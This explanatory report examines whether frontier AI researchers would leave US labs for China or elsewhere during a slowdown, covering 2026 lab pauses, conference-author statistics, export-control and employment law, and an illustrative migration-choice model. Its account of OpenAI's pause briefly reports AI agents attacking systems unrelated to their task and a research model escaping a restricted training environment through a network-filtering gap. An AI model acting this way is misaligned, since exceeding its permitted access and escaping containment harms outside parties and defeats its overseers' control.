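# Where frontier AI researchers would go if leading US labs slowed

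## Who frontier researchers are and what a slowdown would change for them

Frontier AI researchers are the scientists and engineers whose work directly advances the training of the most capable AI models. There are probably a few thousand of them. Most work for a handful of companies, and many of the researchers in the United States came from abroad, often as students. In 2026 the leading US labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London) came under pressure, some of it from their own staff, to build more capable models more slowly. Two of them held back some training for a few weeks. If the labs slowed down for much longer, their researchers would have to decide whether to stay, join another American company, move to an overseas office, go to a Chinese, European or Gulf employer, or give up AI work.

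A common objection to slowing down frontier AI development is that researchers would move elsewhere, above all to China, and continue their work there. If many did, a slowdown would gain less time than its planners expect. The objection is weak if few would leave, though other objections may still hold.

A slowdown here means a deliberate reduction, voluntary or required by law, in how fast the leading US labs make their models more capable. A lab that slows because it runs short of chips, money or ideas doesn't count. The definition covers both a six-week delay at one company and a ten-year legal cap on all of them, which researchers would experience very differently. "Frontier researchers" include engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips working through a training run and may never be named on a paper. The term excludes a lab's lawyers and salespeople, as well as most academics who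 publish on machine learning. Most statistics on AI talent count people who publish papers, so they miss some frontier researchers and include many people who aren't.

### Know-how and computing power

Frontier AI work needs vast computing power, large datasets and a highly skilled workforce, according to *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025). The workforce's contribution is harder to see than that of chips or data, because much of it is never written down.

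Pretraining is the long opening stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. A team commits a large share of its chips to a single configuration for weeks or months, and it can't try many variants at full size. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models and judge which results will hold up at a far larger scale, since some don't. They also have to choose the data and their proportions, notice when a curve on a monitor looks wrong, and decide whether to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model or let the run continue. Published papers mostly give the recipe that worked. The people who sat through the failed attempts remember what went wrong, and that memory is a large part of what an employer gains by hiring one of them.

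Pay is the closest thing to a measure of what researchers' unpublished knowledge is worth. Fry and Glennon note that leading AI scientists at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic negotiate pay comparable to that of elite athletes. Companies would be unlikely to offer that much for knowledge they could get from a paper, though high pay may also reflect raw ability or a wish to keep a researcher away from a competitor.

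Researchers' know-how is much less useful without chips. Only 32 countries host data centres specialised for AI, and American firms operate nearly two-thirds of the world's AI computing hubs, according to figures that Fry and Glennon cite. A researcher who moves to another country loses access to the old employer's cluster, so the move advances the frontier there only if the new employer has enough computing power to use what the researcher knows.

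AI is also changing how much individual researchers matter. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This could mean that a lab with good AI assistance needs fewer experienced people, which would make any departure less damaging, or equally that each experienced person now directs far more work and is more valuable to whoever hires them. Either way, head count is a poorer guide to a country's strength than it was a few years ago.

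### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about the prospect of AI systems that automate AI research. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace such work deliberately. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They appealed to the government because every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

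The statement's signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. Christian Ryan of Anthropic added a personal comment that begins, "As a foreign national, I see a US-supported effort as existential". This is one person's view, and signing a statement is much easier than giving up one's work for a year. Still, a sizeable part of the workforce, including some of the people who direct it, had said publicly that they might want a slower pace. It would therefore be wrong to predict who would leave by assuming that every researcher would resent a slowdown.

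OpenAI soon slowed down for its own reasons. It gave two in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. Its AI agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and preliminary evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused again after a research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, that pause lasted until 1 October.

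Also in September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the employees' phrase into a three-step plan:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic bound itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
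3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. The aim was to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Researchers would spend that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend.

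The US government did not act on the idea of a limit. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The slowdowns of 2026 were therefore the companies' own choice, and each company could end its own at any time.

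In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. No incident had prompted the decision, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety progress by January was not good enough. He also proposed legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

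Amodei called the six-week pretraining pause very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned its chips to later stages of training anyway. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, modelled the pause and found that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), writing for that group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while negotiating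 with China.

### What a longer slowdown would take away

In all of these episodes, the researchers kept their jobs and pay, though the companies gave some of them different work. OpenAI moved resources to safety, and another LessWrong commenter, Roger Dearnaley, read Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so staff who held shares did not lose out either, though one day's trading is weak evidence that the announcement caused the rise. Another big run is due in January, and few people would move their families rather than wait for it.

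So 2026 provides almost no evidence of where researchers would go. A slowdown would have to be deeper, longer or both before it could make people leave, closer to Amodei's year or two or Lifland's many years than to six weeks. It would also probably have to cover every leading lab, since in 2026 a frustrated researcher could have moved to a competitor that was still training models.

Such a slowdown would take away the frontier work that drew many of these people to companies. In most sciences, moving to industry takes a researcher away from the frontier, but Fry and Glennon point out that AI companies often have more to offer than universities because they have the large computing clusters, the proprietary data and the teams. One doctoral adviser they interviewed explained that students go to firms that "have big compute clusters, and they can spend way more". A researcher who specializes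 in very large training runs would lose that work if their lab were forbidden to do it, though they would keep their salary for a while. A researcher who studies how models go wrong might get more colleagues and more chips.

Amodei argues that caution even helps with hiring. According to the November essay, many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying so, and those recruits chose a company that was both cautious and near the frontier. Their choices don't show whether they would join a cautious company that had stopped advancing.

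### Where elite researchers come from and where they work

Any estimate of how many people might leave for a given country has to start from who is in the United States now. The most recent large count is *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the Carnegie Endowment's Carnegie China centre published on 23 September 2026. It covers the 25,677 people who wrote the 5,823 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For more than 10,000 of them, about 40 per cent, Ma and Yang traced a full career from first degree to current employer. The career histories came from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses to handle submissions, where researchers enter their own details. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI tools and had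 people check the results.

The study treats the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin, and it has no data on birthplace or citizenship. A "Chinese-origin researcher" is therefore someone with a first degree from China, and someone born in Shanghai who went to college in California counts as American.

Ma and Yang continued a series that MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank, ran until it closed in 2025. The first edition sampled 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the second covered the 2022 conference. The figures have changed a lot since the second edition. The decimals in the place-of-work figures come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

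| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of researchers working in the US | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Share working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Share with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

Only 13 per cent of the 2025 group took their first degree in the United States. The US retention rate, the share of researchers with an American first degree who work in the country, is 89 per cent. The equivalent rate is 77 per cent for South Korea, 69 per cent for China and 60 per cent for Europe. The US rate excludes researchers with foreign first degrees, so it does not measure how many of them stay in the United States.

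The study's headline figure of 30 to 1 compares the sizes of two groups of researchers, counted where they were at one moment. Carnegie's line for 2022 gives the comparison as 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the US for every US-origin researcher in China. The figure is easy to misread because Carnegie labels it a balance of "talent flows", which suggests people moving in both directions during a year. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes it that way, stating that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one had made the reverse move to China.

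The difference matters for measuring return migration. If a researcher with a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing spends eight years at a Californian lab and then returns to work for a Chinese company, the large side of the ratio falls by one. The small side doesn't change, because the researcher is not of US origin, so the ratio never records such returns as moves to China. The same researcher would raise China's retention rate, which doesn't distinguish people who return from those who never left. The rise from 57 to 69 per cent could therefore come from graduates staying, emigrants returning, or both. Ma and Yang attribute it to graduates staying, and suggest that more AI jobs in China and tighter US visa rules are the causes.

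The ratio also depends on a very small number of US-origin researchers in China. KrASIA, an Asian business news site, puts the Chinese-trained share of top researchers at US organisations at 38 per cent in 2022, and Ma and Yang found that the share then rose by four points. Forty-two per cent of the roughly 3,500 people in the new sample who work in the United States is about 1,500, so a ratio of thirty to one implies about 50 US-origin researchers in China. Ten more or fewer would move the ratio to 25 or 37. The 2022 ratio came from a much smaller sample and must rest on even fewer people, so the fall from 46 to 30 is weak evidence of a real change.

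Carnegie's "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025", and its net loss of 1,729 for China, reflect decades of migration, not one year's arrivals and departures. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives the exact sample size as 10,280. Applying the published percentages to that sample, and subtracting the number of people who took a first degree in each country from the number who work there, reproduces both figures to within rounding. By the same arithmetic, nearly two-thirds of the researchers working in the United States took their first degree elsewhere.

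The count of 2025 authors is a snapshot, so it can't show whether people who settled in the United States later leave. That requires following the same people over time, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment did. Of the 100 Chinese-origin authors from 2019 he tracked, 87 were still in the country in 2025. The 2025 count also may not yet reflect recent US visa restrictions and cuts to research funding, because many of the 2025 authors chose where to study or work several years earlier. IANS also relayed this caution.

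### How well conference authors stand in for lab staff

NeurIPS authors, whom Ma and Yang call the "Navy Seals" of their field, are a different elite from the people who train frontier models. The top three workplaces in the 2025 ranking are universities: Peking, Tsinghua and South Korea's KAIST. Authors work on a broad range of technical problems, many have never worked on a frontier training run, and a good number are presumably still students. A company that regards its training methods as trade secrets also has strong reason not to submit them to a conference.

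This probably biases the comparison between countries. Google ranked first in 2022, but Peking University has since taken its place. Part of that change is real growth in Chinese research, and part may be that American companies now publish less of their best work. If so, some of the US decline from 46 to 34 per cent reflects secrecy rather than researchers leaving. The published figures do not separate the two. The count does support the conclusion that China now educates more than half of the people who reach this level and that most of them work there, though this too depends on how one counts. *The Economist* put the share of 2025 authors who started out in China at 51 per cent, against Carnegie's 57, according to 凤凰网.

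Few figures exist for the labs themselves, and they differ. The same Phoenix article cites two. *The Economist* found that 15 per cent of the people OpenAI credited for GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025, had at least one degree from a Chinese university. A leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab, set up in 2025, showed that half came from China. Fry and Glennon report that the 11 top scientists Meta hired for the lab's launch were all immigrants, mostly from India and China, and that almost all had doctorates from US universities.

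The gap between 15 and 50 per cent has several likely causes. A count by Chinese degree misses anyone who left China before university, while "from China" on a leaked list may well include them. A credits list for a large product can include many people outside core research. Meta was assembling a small team of stars at extraordinary pay, which may not resemble a lab's ordinary staff. OpenAI's figure is also far below the roughly 42 per cent for conference authors in the United States, which fits the suspicion that those authors include many Chinese graduate students at American universities. Neither count covers Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

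A lab with 1,000 researchers might therefore have 150 or 500 with ties to China, depending on which count one trusts. Any estimate of how many could go back has the same uncertainty, even before considering whether they would want to.

Fry and Glennon's study is the best available account of how foreign researchers reach these companies. They examined the careers of 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates from top US programmes, using data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and added surveys and interviews. Over half of these graduates were immigrants, again judged by where they took their first degree, and almost 30 per cent came from low- and middle-income Asian countries, mainly India and China.

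Fry and Glennon describe a route with three stages. First, American departments find it hard to assess applicants from abroad, and those from the Asian countries in question end up with an adviser from their own country more often than chance would predict. These advisers know the foreign universities and how they grade. During the doctorate, these students work with industry more than Americans do, and how much they do so depends more on their adviser's company contacts than it does for Americans. After graduating, they are more likely than Americans to take jobs at top AI firms, and those who do are more likely to have come in through an internship. These results are correlations, and some of the difference reflects who chooses to come, since immigrant students told Fry and Glennon that they had wanted careers in industry before they started.

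Fry and Glennon warn that trouble at any of the three stages could interrupt the supply, and they mention limits on student numbers, on hiring foreign faculty and on collaboration with companies. They did not study a slowdown, but a slowdown that led labs to hire fewer people would affect internships most, and therefore students who are not yet frontier researchers. If a Chinese doctoral student in Pittsburgh found no internship in California and took a job in Hangzhou, that would not count as a departure from any US lab, but the next survey of conference authors would record one more Chinese-origin researcher working in China.

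## How the legal reach of a slowdown decides which moves remain open

A researcher who wants to keep training frontier models during a slowdown has to find an employer that the slowdown doesn't bind. How hard that is depends on the slowdown's legal reach, or which places, companies and people it covers. A pause at one company leaves almost every alternative open, while a treaty that included China would leave very few.

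### From one lab's pause to a treaty

When a single lab pauses voluntarily, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, it restricts only its current staff. They can still leave to join a competitor that is training models, start a company or go abroad. The lab also decides whether its overseas offices pause, and it would gain little by pausing work in San Francisco while its London office continued.

If US labs agreed to slow down, researchers couldn't avoid the slowdown by moving to another lab that had signed the agreement. The legal difficulty Amodei alluded to is probably antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can face civil and criminal liability. It would also be legally risky for the labs to promise not to hire each other's staff. The Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies over such promises in 2010, and four of the six later paid $415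 million to settle a class action by their employees. Even a lawful agreement would bind only its signatories, so researchers with enough funding could start a new company that wasn't subject to it.

A federal law that limited frontier training on US soil would close off moves to a rival US lab or a new American startup. It would not stop Google DeepMind from training models in London, and a Google researcher in California could move there without changing employer. Congress would also have to decide what counts as work on US soil, because someone in Palo Alto can direct a training run on chips in Norway.

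A law that bound US companies worldwide would stop researchers from continuing the restricted work at those companies' overseas offices, but only if it were drafted carefully. The definition of a "US person" in export law covers companies organised under US law and their foreign branches. Google DeepMind's British company is organised under British law, so a statute that used the same definition might not cover it. US sanctions on Cuba and Iran also cover foreign companies that Americans own or control. A startup that American researchers founded in Toronto with Canadian money would still be outside such a law.

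The next step is to bind US persons wherever they work. For individuals, the export-law definition covers citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), protected refugees, and anyone else physically in the United States. A French researcher working in Palo Alto on an H-1B, the main temporary work visa for skilled employees, is therefore a US person until they leave the country. This rule would bar Americans and green-card holders from working for foreign employers, but everyone else willing to leave could still do so.

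An international agreement would close off frontier work in each country that joined and enforced it. Treaties often oblige governments to police only their own territory, but the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires each member to punish its own nationals for banned activities anywhere in the world. An AI treaty could copy that clause.

In the table, "open" means only that a researcher could lawfully do frontier work there. The employer may still lack the chips, or the researcher may be unable to get a visa. The three US laws are cumulative, so a law on US persons also covers US companies and US soil.

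| Design | Another leading US lab | New US startup | Overseas office of a US lab | Foreign employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab's voluntary pause | Open | Open | Open at other labs | Open |
| Agreement among US labs | Closed at labs that sign | Open | Depends on the terms | Open |
| US law on work on US soil | Closed | Closed | Open | Open |
| US law on US companies worldwide | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
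| US law on US persons everywhere | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed to citizens and green-card holders; open to others once they leave |
| International agreement | Closed | Closed | Closed in member countries | Closed in member countries; open elsewhere unless members also bind their nationals |

Researchers could still move to a foreign employer under four of the six designs, and some could do so under all six. The objection that researchers would simply go to China is therefore strongest against the slowdowns that are easiest to arrange. Those slowdowns also leave the most alternatives closer to home. The exception is a law that applies only on US soil, which closes off all American employers' domestic sites but doesn't affect anything abroad.

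### How export law treats know-how and people

The US export-control system is the closest thing the country has to a restriction on where researchers work. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system and issues export licences, each of which permits someone to send a particular item to a particular recipient.

Items include "technology", which in export law means technical information for developing, making or using something. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, taking technology out of the United States in any manner is an export, and US-origin technology stays within BIS's jurisdiction wherever it goes. Most of it needs no licence. The need for one depends on whether the information is on the Commerce Control List, which country it is going to, who will receive it and what they will use it for.

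If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague, or lets the colleague inspect it, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to guidance from BIS, the employer needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same information to that country, and the rule doesn't apply to green-card holders. So a chip company may need a licence to show a design to a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, but not to one with a green card.

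These controls follow the information. BIS also has rules that follow the person, and in October 2022 it used them against China's chip industry.

### The 2022 rule on Americans in Chinese chipmaking

On 7 October 2022 BIS released controls on advanced chips, including a requirement that US persons get a licence for specific activities that support the development or production of certain chips in China (BIS, 2022). No earlier rule had affected ordinary commercial jobs on this scale, though a 2021 rule had already barred US persons from supporting Chinese military intelligence. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, therefore slightly overstated the change by calling it the first time that export controls on China had extended to people. Gordon cited a Nikkei Asia estimate that hundreds of executives and professionals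 with US citizenship could be affected.

Companies reacted within days. Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, told its American employees to stop research work immediately, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its US-based staff to stop all dealings with Chinese customers. Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese memory-chip maker, let several core employees with US citizenship resign, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (2022). Semiconductor Digest published an account of resignations there and at three other Chinese chip organisations.

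Some of these people did not want to leave China. Sixth Tone described Chinese-American staff choosing between their citizenship and their jobs, and quoted an executive who thought that returnees in the industry had "a strong will to stay in China". At least one prominent figure eventually chose China. AMEC, a chip-equipment company in Shanghai, listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as a Chinese national in its 2024 annual report, after years of listing Yin as American.

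None of these reports gives the number of people who left China, moved to unrestricted work or gave up a passport. Some departures also had other causes, as RSIS (2022), a Singaporean school of international studies, noted that some American staff had already left over China's COVID restrictions. Employers also decided much of what happened. Yangtze Memory depended on American equipment and had strong reasons to avoid a violation, so it asked US citizens and green-card holders to leave, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*.

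As that headline suggests, the first reactions went further than the rule required. The version in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*) covers people who authorise or carry out shipments or transfers to advanced Chinese chip plants, or who service the equipment. Clerical work is exempt. So is anyone who works for a company headquartered in the United States or in a listed group of friendly countries, unless a company from China or another country under a US arms embargo owns a majority of it. According to Mondaq, BIS said it revised the rule in 2023 so that Americans could keep working for companies from closely allied countries. The United Arab Emirates joined one of the listed country groups in July 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), so an American who works for an Emirati company is now exempt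 as well.

The 2022 episode is the best evidence that a rule on persons can work quickly, at least when employers have something to lose. That rule moved people out of jobs they already held in China, whereas a slowdown law would have to keep people in California from taking such jobs. This is probably easier, because many of them would have spent years building a life in the United States and would be reluctant to risk it. The law would not deter researchers who had already decided to leave for good.

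### What would have to change to cover AI training

None of these rules makes it unlawful in itself for an American to train AI models at a Chinese company, but some could restrict such work. A US person needs a licence to take a job that they know may assist Chinese military intelligence, and BIS's default is to refuse. Under the eCFR text, BIS can also notify a named individual that a planned activity of this kind needs a licence. Even US technology that is not on the export control list can need a licence if it is going to a company on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that has included Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, since January 2025. A researcher who brought a US lab's unpublished methods to Zhipu could therefore break export law, though one who used only general skill and published work probably would not.

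To go further, BIS would first have to put training know-how on the control list. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a related item, the weights of certain advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control exempted models whose weights were already public, and closed models less powerful than the best of those, even if their training had used more than 10^26 calculations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but it remained legally in effect, and the law firm Pillsbury warned companies that they could still be liable under it.

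On 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule rescinded most of the framework and removed the entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The control list therefore no longer has an entry even for finished models. Restoring the old entry wouldn't cover what researchers remember, such as why a training run failed. To control that knowledge, BIS would need a new entry for the technology used to train models above some threshold.

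Such an entry would first affect the labs' own staff. Under the deemed-export rule, a lab might need a licence before telling a foreign employee about its methods. If BIS required licences for China, a Chinese citizen on an H-1B at OpenAI could lose access to the work they were hired to do. They could well go home sooner than if BIS had done nothing, taking with them know-how that the control was meant to keep in the country.

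A restriction on persons that covered every foreign employer would probably need a new act of Congress. BIS may regulate what Americans do abroad on only a few grounds, one of which is support for weapons of mass destruction. It justified the 2022 rule by arguing that advanced chips could support such weapons, and it could try the same argument about a Chinese AI lab. The argument would be very hard to make about Mistral, a French developer.

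### Published research, free speech and people out of reach

Even a well-drafted export control would miss published information and the results of research that scientists intend to publish, because the regulations exclude both. Results come back under BIS's jurisdiction once a company decides to keep them proprietary, as frontier labs probably have with most of what they have learned in recent years. As the rule is worded, however, anything posted on the open internet counts as "published", so an angry researcher could remove a method from export control by posting it. The lab could sue, but that wouldn't make the information secret again.

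The free-speech objection is strongest against a ban on explaining things. Lower courts in the 1990s treated encryption source code as protected speech, and a researcher's account of how to train a model looks at least as much like speech. A ban on working for a particular kind of employer is easier to defend. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations, partly because people could still say what they liked independently. A court might not extend that reasoning to work for an ordinary company in Paris, because the national-security interest is much weaker.

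Enforcement gets harder once the researcher has left. A wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, but BIS has no power to arrest anyone abroad. Its regulations commit its officials to act, as far as possible, consistently with the host country's laws. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and France doesn't extradite its own citizens. That leaves the United States with pressure on people who hope to return or who have family or property there, and on employers that need American supplies.

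Chips are easier to control than people. BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export, so Chinese companies could lawfully use advanced chips in other countries' data centres, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them, while a frontier training run takes tens of thousands. A researcher who joined a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary would be no better off, because the subsidiary's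 ultimate parent is in China. The rule doesn't stop anyone from taking such a job, but it could greatly limit the work they can do there.

### Contracts and trade secrets

Private law already limits some of these moves. These limits are weakest in California, where most of the leading US labs' staff work. The state voids almost any contract term that stops an employee from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. Since 2024, California has refused to recognise such terms even if the employee signed them elsewhere.

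English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable and protects a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to six-month non-competes and some senior researchers to a full year, and kept paying them during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that staff were asking for help escaping their notice periods and non-competes. Google answered that its contracts were in line with market standards. Researchers can still leave under these terms, but after a year away, much of what they know about current methods will be out of date when they start their new job. During a slowdown, a company that wanted to protect its lead could offer the same terms to more people in London, but not in San Francisco.

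Trade-secret law applies in both places and covers information rather than employment. Under the US federal statute, a court can't forbid someone to take a job, and it can attach conditions only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows. Cases therefore tend to depend on whether the person copied files. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential material before leaving for OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there, and for a few months such an order has much the same effect as a non-compete.

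Prosecutors have brought criminal charges in cases involving China. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while working with companies in China. The federal statute covers acts abroad by US citizens and green-card holders, and by anyone else if part of the offence took place in the United States, so copying the files in California is enough. A researcher who takes no files and relies only on memory faces much less legal risk.

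### Two researchers with offers abroad

Suppose two researchers work at the same lab in San Francisco. One is a Chinese citizen with a green card and an offer from an AI company in Hangzhou. The other is a French citizen on an H-1B with an offer from a company in Paris.

If their lab pauses alone, both researchers can accept their offers. An agreement among US labs wouldn't stop them, because neither new employer has signed it. Nor would a law that applies only on US soil or one that covers US companies worldwide, because the jobs are abroad and the employers are foreign. In all four cases the researchers must leave their lab's trade secrets behind, and the one going to Hangzhou should check whether the company is on the Entity List. If the offers had come from an American lab's London office instead, the law covering US companies worldwide would block the move, but the one limited to US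 soil would not.

A law on US persons would affect the two researchers differently. The French citizen couldn't work remotely for the Paris company from San Francisco, but could lawfully do the same work after moving to France. The Chinese citizen would break the law by starting work in Hangzhou while still a permanent resident. Filing a single form to give up the green card would end that restriction, though it wouldn't excuse anything done earlier. The law would therefore be more restrictive for the researcher with the more permanent tie to the United States. If Congress copied the friendly-country exemption from the chip rule, the Chinese citizen could keep the green card and take a job in Paris or Abu Dhabi.

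Under an international agreement, which moves remain open depends on which countries join. If France joins and China does not, the French citizen's offer closes, but the Chinese citizen's stays open unless the United States also binds its permanent residents abroad. If both countries join, both offers close. The French citizen could then lawfully work in a country outside the agreement, unless France had agreed to bind its citizens wherever they are, as it has for chemical weapons.

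## How a researcher chooses between staying and moving

Researchers who can legally take a job abroad still have to want it. A French engineer in San Francisco with an offer in Paris would consider pay, computing power, colleagues, family and whether the work seems worth doing. Economists who study migration often describe such a decision as a choice among a few options, each with a value to the person choosing. This makes it easier to see which parts of the decision a slowdown would change.

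### A model of the choice

The value $V_{ij}$ of option $j$ to researcher $i$ can be written as

$$V_{ij} = \alpha \ln w_{ij} + \beta R_{ij} + \gamma F_{ij} + \delta B_{ij} - M_{ij} - L_{ij}$$

- $w_{ij}$ is pay after tax, including what the researcher expects any company shares to be worth. Because of the logarithm, $\ln$, doubling someone's pay adds the same amount whatever they earned before.
- $R_{ij}$ is the research environment, meaning access to computing power and strong colleagues.
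- $F_{ij}$ stands for family and language ties.
- $B_{ij}$ is how well the work and the employer fit the researcher's beliefs.
- $M_{ij}$ is the cost of moving.
- $L_{ij}$ stands for legal barriers, such as a slow visa or the risk of prosecution. An option that the law closes completely drops off the list.

The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ measure how much the researcher cares about each term. No list covers everything that matters to a person, so the model adds a random term to each option's value. If these random terms are independent and follow what statisticians call a type I extreme value distribution, the probability $P_{ij}$ that researcher $i$ chooses option $j$ is

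$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{V_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{V_{ik}}}$$

Here $e$ is the constant 2.718, and the sum runs over every option $k$ still on the list. Economists call this the multinomial logit formula. The relative probabilities depend only on differences in value, so if one option is worth one unit more than another, the researcher is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it.

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher from abroad who works at a US lab can stay, move to a rival lab for the same pay, work for an employer in their home country for half the pay, or take a job outside AI for a quarter of the pay. All the weights are 1, and the "costs" column combines moving costs and legal barriers.

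| Option (invented numbers) | Pay (ln *w*) | Research | Family | Beliefs | Costs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the current lab | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Rival US lab | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Employer in the home country | −0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Leave AI | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.9 |

Suppose a slowdown lowers the research score from 3 to 1 at every lab it covers. A researcher who welcomes the slowdown gives US labs one extra point for beliefs, and one who resents it takes a point away. The formula then gives these probabilities, rounded to whole numbers:

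| Situation (invented numbers) | Stay | Rival US lab | Home country | Leave AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 79% | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Only the current lab slows | 33% | 55% | 10% | 2% |
| All US labs slow | 63% | 14% | 19% | 4% |
| All slow, and their pay halves | 52% | 11% | 31% | 6% |
| All slow, and the researcher welcomes it | 74% | 16% | 8% | 2% |
| All slow, and the researcher resents it | 45% | 10% | 37% | 7% |

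The job in the home country stays the same in all of these cases, so the researcher becomes six times as likely to choose it when all US labs slow only because the alternatives get worse. A slowdown might also lead foreign employers to make better offers. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August 2026, quotes antra, an opponent of pauses, who thinks few people attempt frontier research elsewhere because the market expects the leading labs to get there first. A pause would weaken that expectation. If the employer in the example doubled its pay, the chance of the researcher choosing the job would rise from 19 to 32 per cent. But antra gives no data, and also says such research needs little computing power, which is hard to reconcile with the size of frontier training runs.

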